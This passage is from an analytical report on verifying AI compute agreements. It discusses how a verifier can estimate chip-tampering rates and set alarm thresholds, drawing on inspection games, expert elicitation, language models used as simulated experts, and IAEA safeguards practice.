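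Munich's inspectors had years of experience with thousands of passengers. A chip verifier with 50 operators would have much less opportunity to settle into an equilibrium. The theory also requires each side to know the other's payoffs and know that the other knows them. Banks and colleagues consider this assumption often unrealistic, especially in security, where opponents hide information. The 2% is therefore a poor forecast, but the game shows that the inspection plan affects the rate the verifier is trying to estimate.

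### Operators that do not fit the calculation

A verifier who estimates the tampering rate from incentives may leave out the motive that leads operators to tamper. Iraq obstructed international inspections after it had suspended its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A chip operator might similarly interfere with a safeguard because it feared that the safeguard's reports would expose its customers' data or its own research. Baker and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information among the risks of verification. An estimate based on resale prices would miss this motive.

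Many operators would comply even when they would gain from tampering, out of habit, respect for the law or loyalty to a government. Adversarial risk analysis can account for this as part of what Banks and colleagues call *concept uncertainty*, which is doubt about how an opponent makes decisions. If 80% of operators never consider tampering (an invented share), the 2.3% rate falls to about 0.5%.

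Those who do consider it act on the risk they perceive. The operator in the earlier example would lose money by tampering with 1,000 chips, because its gain of $20 million is less than its total expected cost of $55.5 million. If it believed the chance of being caught was 2.5% instead of the actual 25%, it would expect a total cost of only $10.5 million and go ahead with the tampering.

An operator is an organization, so the person who tampers may not bear the company's losses. In the Supermicro case, the company says the accused deceived it. An employee who earns money from a secret deal risks prison, but the company loses its supply of chips. The verifier would need a separate calculation for employees, with a smaller gain and a different penalty.

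### Brown and Cox's critique

A more basic objection is that risk estimates can go wrong because attackers react to them. Brown and Cox (2011) argued this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* about a method that the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism. The method was developed for engineered systems, and it multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage it would do.

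In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defenders may be ready for, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. He chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts ranked most likely never happen. Another attacker, unsure what will work, picks whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then prove correct. A chip verifier would make its own predictions wrong, as in the first case, if it published a list of low-risk operators and inspected them less often.

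Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A defender who assumes that the attacker will choose the attack more likely to succeed will predict B with certainty. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he will choose B 60% of the time and A the other 40%. In their example, each successful attack would kill a million people, and concentrating the defenses on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting them between A and B saves 576,000.

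Chip operators have the same advantage, because they can test a tampering method on their own hardware before using it at scale. A verifier might give a method a 10% chance of working, but an operator that goes ahead with it will often already know that it works.

Ezell and Collins, who co-wrote an article that Brown and Cox criticized, objected in a letter quoted in part in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011). Ezell and Collins wrote that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, that "simple toy examples" do not show that the proposed alternative would work at full scale, and that Brown and Cox had dismissed analysts' judgment without proof. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

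They also cited an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. Its designers aimed for 80% accuracy and found that simple models could nearly reach this by predicting that each country would stay as it was, but those models missed every new conflict. Similarly, if tampering were rare, a model that predicted "no tampering" for every operator every year would look very accurate but never identify a case.

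Brown and Cox are right that one counterexample disproves a general claim but, as their critics point out, a toy example doesn't show how large the error is in practice. Brown and Cox also accept that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn. A simulation of chip operators could first draw whether each one has found a working method, and only then check whether tampering is worthwhile. Brown and Cox's critique therefore weakens the case for a single fixed probability more than the case for adversarial risk analysis, although the verifier would still have to guess how often operators find such methods.

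When Brown and Cox consider the attacker's knowledge impossible to determine, they recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list.

### Announcing the plan changes the rate

An operator's reaction can also help the verifier. If the verifier in the small game above publicly commits to inspecting 6% of the time, an operator that tampered would lose $0.4 million on average, so it complies. At 4%, it would gain $0.4 million on average, so it tampers. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this result to a series of inspections, showing that if the inspector can commit to its strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The commitment has to be believable, because a verifier facing an honest operator is tempted to skip the inspection and save the $20,000.

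Avenhaus finds the same effect for alarm thresholds in a model with false alarms. The other side complies if the verifier credibly announces a test sensitive enough to make cheating unprofitable, and cheats if the test is any less sensitive. Payoffs vary among real operators, so the rate across a fleet would change more gradually. A verifier that estimates the tampering rate and then announces an alarm threshold based on it may still make its estimate out of date. It should estimate the rate it expects under the announced threshold, and revise the estimate whenever it changes the threshold or the number of inspections.

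## Asking experts for the rate

Nuclear treaties suggest an operator rate of 0.2% to 10% a year, and chip smuggling suggests 0.02% to 5%. To narrow these ranges, a verifier has to judge how closely a cloud provider resembles a state or a smuggler, how hard a particular safeguard is to defeat, and how much to trust an intelligence report about one operator. No dataset covers all of this. A hardware engineer may know that an attack takes a laboratory and a day's work per chip, while an export investigator may know that the companies most likely to cheat are small fronts with no engineers. Together these facts suggest a low rate, but someone still has to combine them into an estimate.

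*Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for turning such knowledge into numbers. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Elicited Expert Knowledge* argues for it by citing rare events, such as a failure of nuclear deterrence, for which experts may be the only source of information for long periods.

### Running an elicitation

Many procedures build on the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first give estimates and reasons separately, then a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary and the experts revise their estimates (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

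For governed chips, the organizer might recruit twelve people, four each from hardware security, export enforcement and treaty verification. Few people know all three fields, so the organizer would split the problem into quantities that each expert can think about separately:

- **Operator rate:** Out of 1,000 operators like these, how many will tamper with at least one governed chip in the next year?
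- **Affected share:** When an operator tampers, what fraction of its chips does it tamper with?
- **Detection probability:** If somebody has tampered with a chip, what is the chance that the verifier's test flags it?

The detection question discourages experts from counting only the tampering that they expect to come to light.

Each expert then gives a range as well as a best guess. In *IDEA*, a modified Delphi procedure whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this sequence to reduce overconfidence. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) told its experts that the best guess need not be in the middle of the range. This matters for tampering,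 where an expert might reasonably answer 0.5% with a range from 0.01% to 10%.

Next, the experts discuss their answers. One may have assumed that operators can open the chip's enclosure unobserved, and another that cameras watch every server. They then answer again in private, and the organizer combines the second-round estimates.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private estimates and a discussion, but the group then agrees on one probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. This avoids the need for a formula to combine the estimates, though a senior or forceful member can sway the result. IDEA keeps the experts' final estimates separate, so their disagreement stays visible, but the organizer has to choose how to combine the estimates.

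Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### Cooke's method

The simplest way to combine the experts' answers is to weight them equally. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed an alternative called the *classical model*, which weights each expert by performance on test questions whose answers only the organizers know.

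For each test question, the expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three values create four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match these percentages at least as badly as the real expert did:

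C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in the four bands. The first expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which give a score of about 0.62. The second expert's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, which give a score of about 0.006.

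The method multiplies this score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 100 times the weight of the second, even though the first's ranges contained the truth 16 times out of 20 and the second's 12 times. Organizers can also set a minimum score and give anyone below it no weight, as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains.

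Experts are worth testing because many are inaccurate. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, examined 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. There is also evidence that Cooke's weights improve the combined estimate, but it is less independent. In an earlier comparison of 45 cases, his weights beat equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and scored the experts on the same questions that had set their weights. Reusing the questions gave his weights an advantage over equal weights.

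Colson and Cooke (2017) reported similar success in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, where performance weights did better in all but one of the 33 newer studies. They then addressed the objection by using some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to check the result. Cooke wrote in Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* that this work demonstrated the method's validity on questions outside the scoring set. He is judging his own method, but splitting the questions is the right test, and it answers the more serious half of the objection.

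*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the experts' weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. The calibration formula also treats test questions as independent, but if five questions all depend on how many investigators the Commerce Department hires, one misjudgment can produce five misses. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions.

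### Three experts, one number

Even with equal weights, the organizer has to choose an average. Suppose three experts estimate the share of governed chips that operators tamper with at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Two common averages give:

Arithmetic mean: (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.34%

Geometric mean: (0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.000001)^(1/3) = 0.01%

In the invented fleet of a million chips, the arithmetic mean implies about 3,400 tampered chips and the geometric mean implies 100. The experts and their evidence are the same in both cases, so the 34-fold difference comes only from the pooling rule.

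The arithmetic mean makes sense if the verifier thinks one expert is right but doesn't know which. The rate then has a one-in-three chance of being 1%, and that chance accounts for nearly all of the expected tampering. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are making noisy guesses at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to answers that are far too low, and the arithmetic mean to answers that are far too high. If the most optimistic expert changed 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the geometric mean would fall tenfold, but the arithmetic mean would hardly move. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. If the most pessimistic expert changed 1% to 10%, the arithmetic mean would rise about tenfold, but the geometric mean would only double.

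The arithmetic mean is the better default for a verifier that wants the expected number of tampered chips and has no reason to trust one expert over another. But the verifier should publish the separate estimates too, because readers can't tell from 0.34% alone that two of the three experts think the rate is far lower.

If the organizer asks separately what share of operators tamper and what share of their chips they tamper with, the organizer should multiply each expert's two answers before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert expects 10% of operators to tamper with 0.1% of their chips, and another expects 0.1% of operators to tamper with 10% of theirs. Both believe that operators tamper with 1 chip in 10,000. Averaging first gives 5.05% for each share, and multiplying those averages gives about 1 chip in 400, which is about 25 times what either expert believes.

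### What 85 experts expected in 2005

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire on weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts, and 85 returned it. He chose people whose opinions he valued and did not intend a scientific poll, as he explained in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The experts answered only once, without discussion.

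Experts expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. Since then, only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers, first testing a weapon in 2006.

| Period | Median forecast of new nuclear states | Actual number | Experts who forecast 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1 | Not reported separately |
| 10 years | 4 | 1 | 8 of 77 |
| 20 years | 6 | 1 | 3 of 63 |

The forecasts of attacks also look too high, but the evidence is weaker. On average, the experts put the chance over the next ten years at 29% for a nuclear attack, 33% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a radioactive "dirty bomb". *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by the time of writing, and calls the experts' predictive record poor.

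If the four risks were independent and the averages correct, there was still a 20% chance of ten years without any such attack. Fifteen years without one is stronger evidence against the estimates, because the chance of that would have been about 6% if the experts' average five-year risks had continued unchanged. Lugar noted that the risks were not independent, so these figures are only rough. The experts also overestimated the number of new nuclear states, which is clearer evidence of a bias toward alarm.

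The questionnaire's design may have contributed. Its charts grouped all answers above zero and below 10%, so an answer of 9% looked the same as one of 0.1%. An elicitation on tampering would need a scale that extends down to 1 in 100,000 or lower. Booker and colleagues also found a suspicious cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. For a dirty bomb within ten years, 21% of experts chose that band, compared with 6% for the band below and 1% for the band above. Some of them may have used 50% to mean "I don't know". That would badly distort an estimate for a rare event, because if nine experts said 0.1% and one said 50%, the arithmetic mean would be 5.1%.

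Most writers who cited Lugar's numbers were less cautious about them than he was. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classified 105 of them as uncritical. In an appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote researchers who asked Lugar's office for the individual anonymous answers, which would have allowed a better analysis. The office declined on privacy grounds. A body that asks experts about tampering should first get their consent to publish individual answers.

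### The bioterrorism review

The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, according to the National Academies. The assessment relied on experts for many of the probabilities in its model. The National Academies' research arm then reviewed it at the department's request.

The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also criticized the probability models as needlessly complicated, with far more detail than the data could support. Finally, it questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behavior, the issue that Brown and Cox later pursued. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department of Homeland Security promised to use the input that was credible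 and substantiated.

Splitting tampering into many technical steps can look more rigorous but make the estimate worse, because each step needs another expert guess. If experts set each of ten probabilities 50% too high, the product would be too high by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the errors went in random directions, many would cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 3.6. Estimating the share of tampered chips requires multiplying only the operator rate and the affected share, so the same overestimate in both would make the result 2.25 times too high.

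### Language models as experts

Researchers have recently used both people and language models to estimate risks from AI. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Their answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. Language models instructed to act as experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts but lower estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty.

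Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on success rates that were already known. They hid one AI system's rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed a panel of five experts the other systems' results, and asked the panel to estimate the hidden rate. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, the correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98 across three sets of tasks, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

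That accuracy would be of little use for estimating tampering. An error of five percentage points is small when the true rate is 40%, but if the true operator rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 5.1% is 51 times the true rate. The panels could also use results from similar systems, but nobody has tampering rates for similar operators. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and tasks, the correlation fell to 0.30 or lower in all three tests, and below zero in two.

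The stated ranges were less reliable than the estimates and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Adding more simulated experts may not help much. In a ransomware study, estimates from different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after the personas saw the panel's feedback. Estimates from the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback, so twelve personas on one model provide closer to one independent opinion than twelve.

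Cooke's method can help sort good models from bad ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that its weights were most useful when the group included unreliable models, while simple averages did well when all the models were strong.

Human expert panels can disagree so much that a model's agreement with one is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. In one study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of human experts answered the same questions about AI-assisted malware, and their averages differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points.

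A more promising use of language models is to find badly worded questions before human experts see them. One question about ransomware was how much a victim pays. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two, which averages in the victims who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz spotted the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question, and got answers much closer to the human ones. An expert could make the same mistake when estimating the affected share, by averaging over all operators instead of only those that tamper.

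### Why agreement may mean little

An expert on tampering may wait decades for the kind of feedback a weather forecaster gets the next day. Suppose one expert puts the operator rate at 0.1% a year and another at 0.01%. With 50 operators, the chance of ten years without a single case is 61% if the first is right and 95% if the second is. Ten years without a case would therefore only slightly favor the second expert's estimate, even if the verifier were sure to detect every case.

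Experts' answers are also not independent, because most people who work on chip smuggling know the estimates by Epoch AI and CNAS, which themselves share assumptions. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging twelve experts' answers is only as precise as averaging 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. A discussion can make the answers agree more closely without adding any evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure, so news coverage can push all their answers in the same direction. A panel that met the week after the Supermicro indictment might well have given higher rates than the same panel a month earlier.

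Employers and careers can also bias estimates. The journalist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, wrote of the experts in the Lugar survey that "greater risk increases the value of their expertise". A company that sells tamper-proof enclosures benefits from a high estimate, and a chipmaker that opposes new rules benefits from a low one. The organizer could report the answers by type of employer to show how far they differ, since recruiting from both sides would not guarantee that the biases cancel.

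Government experts may have the best evidence but be unable to share it. An official who has seen a secret report of tampering can raise her estimate but can't explain why, so the other panelists can't check her reasoning or learn from it. One solution is to run a second panel of people with security clearances and publish both results. Any difference between them would be hard to interpret, because the two malware panels differed by 16.6 points even though they weren't divided by clearance.

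### Questions that could score chip experts now

Nobody can yet score experts on the tampering rate itself, but an organizer could start testing them on related quantities. These are possible questions:

| Test question | Field it tests | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Of 1,000 chips known to be clean, how many will fail a firmware check in a month? | Hardware security | One month |
| How many hours will hired engineers need to defeat a particular safeguard? | Hardware security | At the end of the trial |
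| What will a restricted NVIDIA server sell for in China in three months? | Export enforcement | Three months |
| How many people will US prosecutors charge with chip smuggling in the next six months? | Export enforcement | Six months |
| For how many states will the IAEA's next annual report leave the question of undeclared nuclear activity open? | Treaty verification | When the report appears |
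| In a past series of roadside checks, what share of exhaust defects was deliberate? | All three | Already known to the organizer |

The trial with hired engineers is probably the most valuable because it also produces evidence about how hard tampering is. The question about Chinese prices is easier to run but less relevant, because an expert could know the market well and still misjudge how smugglers would respond to a safeguard.

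None of these questions tests whether an expert can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. To test that, the organizer could ask about many unlikely events at once, such as whether each of 200 data-center operators will disclose a serious security breach within three months. An expert who says 1% for each expects about two disclosures. If ten operators disclosed breaches, the organizer would know that the expert's estimates had been much too low.

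## Setting the alarm without a prior

A verifier could study all of these estimates and still refuse to adopt one. The treaty and smuggling records together support operator rates from 0.02% to 10% a year, so whatever figure the verifier chose, an operator's lawyers could argue for a much lower one. The figure would also sound like an accusation. A company that had never altered a chip would learn that inspectors considered it 2% likely to cheat, and a treaty member would ask why its figure was higher than its neighbor's. A government acting as verifier could also raise the rate for a rival's companies and lower it for an ally's, and political motives would be hard to prove with no record to compare the rates against.

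A limit on false alarms avoids much of this trouble. The verifier can measure the false alarm rate on chips known to be clean, while operators watch, and apply the same limit to everyone. An honest operator then knows roughly how many needless inspections to expect, and the verifier doesn't have to make any claim about anyone's honesty.

### Matching false alarms to the number of inspectors

In the *Neyman-Pearson approach*, the verifier sets the highest false alarm rate it will accept, then chooses the test with the highest detection probability within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best test raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio is above a cutoff, set just high enough to keep false alarms within the limit.

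The limit can come from the number of inspections the verifier can afford. Suppose it can inspect 1,000 chips a year in the invented fleet of a million, and tests every chip once a year. Nearly all the chips are clean, so the highest false alarm rate it can handle is about:

1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1%

This limit hardly depends on the prior. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the verifier gets 1,000 false alarms if operators have tampered with 1 chip in 100,000, and 990 if they have tampered with 1 in 100.

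The test used so far has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which would produce five times as many alarms as the inspectors could handle. The verifier can raise the cutoff, but it will then miss more tampering. To see how much more, suppose the test gives each chip a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for clean chips and 4 for tampered ones. An alarm at scores above 2.58 gives the familiar 92% detection and 0.5% false alarms. Other cutoffs give these results (all invented):

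| Alarm above | False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 92% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 82% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 100 | 61% |

Cutting the inspectors' work by four-fifths therefore lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points. If the verifier doubled its capacity to 2,000 inspections, it could accept a false alarm rate of 0.2% and detect 87% of tampered chips. With 100 tampered chips in the fleet, the extra 1,000 inspections would find about five more of them. Whether that is worth the money depends on how common tampering is, which is one reason for the objection that every fixed threshold implies a prior.

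The calculation doesn't set aside any inspections for true alarms. That matters little if there are 82 of them, but if operators had tampered with 1 chip in 100, the inspectors would face over 9,000 alarms. The verifier could at least infer from such a large backlog that there was either widespread tampering or a widespread fault. The limit covers a whole year of testing, so if the verifier tested every chip weekly, the false alarm rate per test would have to be about 0.002%.

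### How nuclear inspectors set their tests

The IAEA has used numerical goals of this kind for decades. They cover how much nuclear material inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, with what probability, and at what risk of a false alarm. An advisory group proposed figures in 1977, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines and not as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The figures later went into the agency's safeguards glossary. This table combines the 2022 edition of the glossary, published by the IAEA, with the time limits in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014):

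| Goal | Figure |
|---|---|
| Amount to detect | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium |
| Time to detect it | One month for material that could go straight into a weapon; three months if it is in irradiated fuel; one year for material that needs enrichment or a reactor first |
| Detection probability | 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection |
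| False alarm rate | Small, for example 1% |

None of these figures is a probability that the state is cheating. According to the glossary, inspectors fix the false alarm rate before running the test to limit the number of false anomalies they have to investigate, which is the same reasoning as matching alarms to inspection capacity.

Inspectors apply the goals most directly when they check a plant's accounts. They compare the amount of material the plant should have according to its records with the amount it measures. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it is almost never zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors test whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

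A plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel might handle 800 kg in each accounting period (an invented amount). The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1% for such plants, or 8 kg here. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the agency has to set the alarm at 2.33 times the uncertainty, or about 19 kg. If someone removes 8 kg, the amount the agency wants to detect, the chance of an alarm is only 9%. To raise that chance to 90%, the plant would have to cut its uncertainty to 2.2 kg. Accounting alone is too weak for a large plant, so the agency supplements it with seals, cameras and other monitoring.

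For items that inspectors can count, the glossary gives a formula for how many to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a cheater could falsify to obtain the amount in question. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a cheater must empty four of them to get 8 kg. Inspectors must check 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, 32 for a 50% chance, and 11 for a 20% chance.

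The same formula works for an operator with 20,000 chips. For a 90% chance of finding at least one tampered chip, inspectors would have to examine about 4,100 chips if the operator had tampered with 10, about 460 if it had tampered with 100, and 5 if it had tampered with 10,000. These numbers assume that inspectors never miss tampering on a chip they examine. The verifier does not need to estimate the tampering rate to use the formula, but it has to decide how many tampered chips would be serious.

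Detection probabilities calculated this way are targets. According to the glossary, the probability achieved also depends on how well the measurements identify a falsified item. The formula cannot be used for secret facilities, because inspectors have no list to sample from. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* instead expects targets for such facilities to state how often the agency analyzes information and, where possible, visits sites.

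### Whether planning by state brings the prior back

Treating every state alike takes a lot of inspection resources. Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed its Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should do at each type of facility. The criteria were based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. In 2000, the agency measured its inspections against goals for both quantity and time but in practice gave more weight to quantity, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the agency's time limits are clear but apply to hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and that the agency lacks the resources to meet them everywhere.

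The agency has increasingly planned its inspections state by state. In 2014 it was using tailor-made plans for 53 states, and *IAEA Safeguards System Implementing the State Level Concept* later reported plans for 132. In its 2014 document, the IAEA said the older criteria would remain the main basis for checking declared facilities in states where it had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. In a 2018 research plan, it listed deriving the intensity and frequency of inspections from performance targets among its top priorities, which suggests the new method was still unfinished.

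For most states, the planning begins with an *acquisition path analysis*, which lists the technically plausible routes to material for a weapon. One route might be to divert uranium from a declared plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in a declared research reactor, and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. The agency sets an objective for detecting each step and ranks the objectives according to what the state can technically do, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors could detect the step, and how many routes include it.

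The agency also considers six facts about the state: the type of agreement and the conclusions the agency has already drawn; the state's nuclear industry; the quality of its own accounting system; which inspection methods the agency can use there; how well the state cooperates; and the agency's past experience with it. The agency can inspect some facilities less often in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. A statistician who gave those states a lower prior would make the same change.

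Member states questioned the approach in 2013. After six technical meetings, the IAEA replied in the 2014 document that path analysis does not involve judgments about a state's intentions. It said the six factors are objective, the list is complete, and political considerations are excluded. It also said it would apply the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement.

The reply is convincing about the routes, since a state with a reprocessing plant has a shorter path to plutonium whatever its government wants. It is less convincing about cooperation and past experience, because anyone estimating the probability of cheating would use the same facts. But a closed list, published in advance and applied to everyone, makes it harder for a powerful member to have a rival inspected more often for political reasons. That protection is valuable even if the agency's plans depend partly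 on judgments about likelihood.

A chip verifier could plan in the same way by listing the routes to successful tampering. One route would be to extract a chip's private key, the secret code that proves its identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as the main security problem for location checks, because whoever has the key can fake the chip's location. The verifier could then more often check older chips without attestation, or sites with the equipment to open chips, without accusing their operators of dishonesty.

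### Choosing the smallest worst-case cost

*Minimax* weighs the harm from missed tampering against the cost of a needless inspection, which the Neyman-Pearson approach does not do. The verifier calculates the expected loss for each alarm threshold under every possible tampering rate, then chooses the threshold whose highest expected loss is smallest.

Suppose a needless inspection costs $20,000 and a missed tampered chip does $1 million of harm (both invented). The expected cost per chip at a tampering rate of π is:

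π × (1 − detection probability) × $1,000,000 + (1 − π) × false alarm rate × $20,000

For any given threshold, this cost is linear in π, so it is highest either when every chip is clean or when operators have tampered with every chip. The minimax threshold makes the costs in these two cases equal. With the suspicion scores used earlier, that threshold is about 1.18. Flagging every chip that scores above it detects 99.8% of tampered chips but also flags 12% of clean ones. In a clean fleet of a million chips, the verifier would spend about $2.4 billion a year on some 119,000 needless inspections.

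That result is absurd because it comes from preparing for a fleet in which operators have tampered with every chip. The verifier can instead look for the worst case only among credible tampering rates, as Brown and Cox recommend for terrorism. If the highest credible rate is 1 chip in 100, the best threshold flags 1.5% of clean chips, or about 15,000 a year. If it is 1 in 1,000, the best threshold flags 0.3%, or about 3,000. In both cases the verifier sets the alarm as if the highest credible rate were the true one. The dispute over the prior then becomes a dispute over the highest credible rate, which anyone who wants more inspections has a reason to raise.

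Minimax is most useful when a single miss would be disastrous and a false alarm does little harm, such as when deciding whether to run a second remote check. It is a poor guide for deciding whether to send inspectors, and a worse one for deciding whether to make an accusation.

### Acting only when the whole range agrees

The verifier can also use a range of priors and act only if every prior in the range leads to the same decision. If the decisions differ, the verifier collects more evidence.

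With the invented costs above, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of tampering is above 2%, because 2% of $1 million is $20,000. Suppose the parties agree only that operators have tampered with between 1 chip in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives three cases:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 | No inspection, even at the highest prior |
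| Between about 20 and 2,000 | Collect more evidence |
| Above about 2,000 | Inspect, even at the lowest prior |

The test used in the earlier sections has a likelihood ratio of 184. After an alarm, the probability of tampering is 0.2% at the low end of the range and 16% at the high end, so the verifier should check further. Suppose the verifier runs an independent remote check that a tampered chip is 20 times as likely to fail as a clean one, and a tenth as likely to pass. If the chip fails, the combined ratio is 3,680 and everyone agrees on an inspection. If it passes, the ratio falls to about 18 and everyone agrees to leave the chip alone.

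This method suits parties that distrust each other, because a government that suspects widespread cheating and a company that thinks it very rare can accept the same decision for different reasons. They still have to agree on the range, but that is easier than agreeing on one number. The disadvantage is that decisions can take longer. The highest prior here is 100 times the lowest, so the evidence needed to justify an inspection is also about 100 times the level at which the verifier can drop the matter. With a wider range, more alarms would remain undecided, and an operator that was tampering would have longer to hide it.

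### Agreeing on the steps before an accusation

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have begun to address how to respond to an alarm. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that records a data center's data traffic and later checks random samples. A mismatch could mean that the operator is cheating, that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit, or that the checking software has made a mistake. The system no longer deters cheating if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

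Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on a series of steps in which the operator discloses more and the verifier investigates further. The process should always end with a finding of "technical error, or malice". He does not specify the steps, and asks readers what the field could learn from inspectors of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

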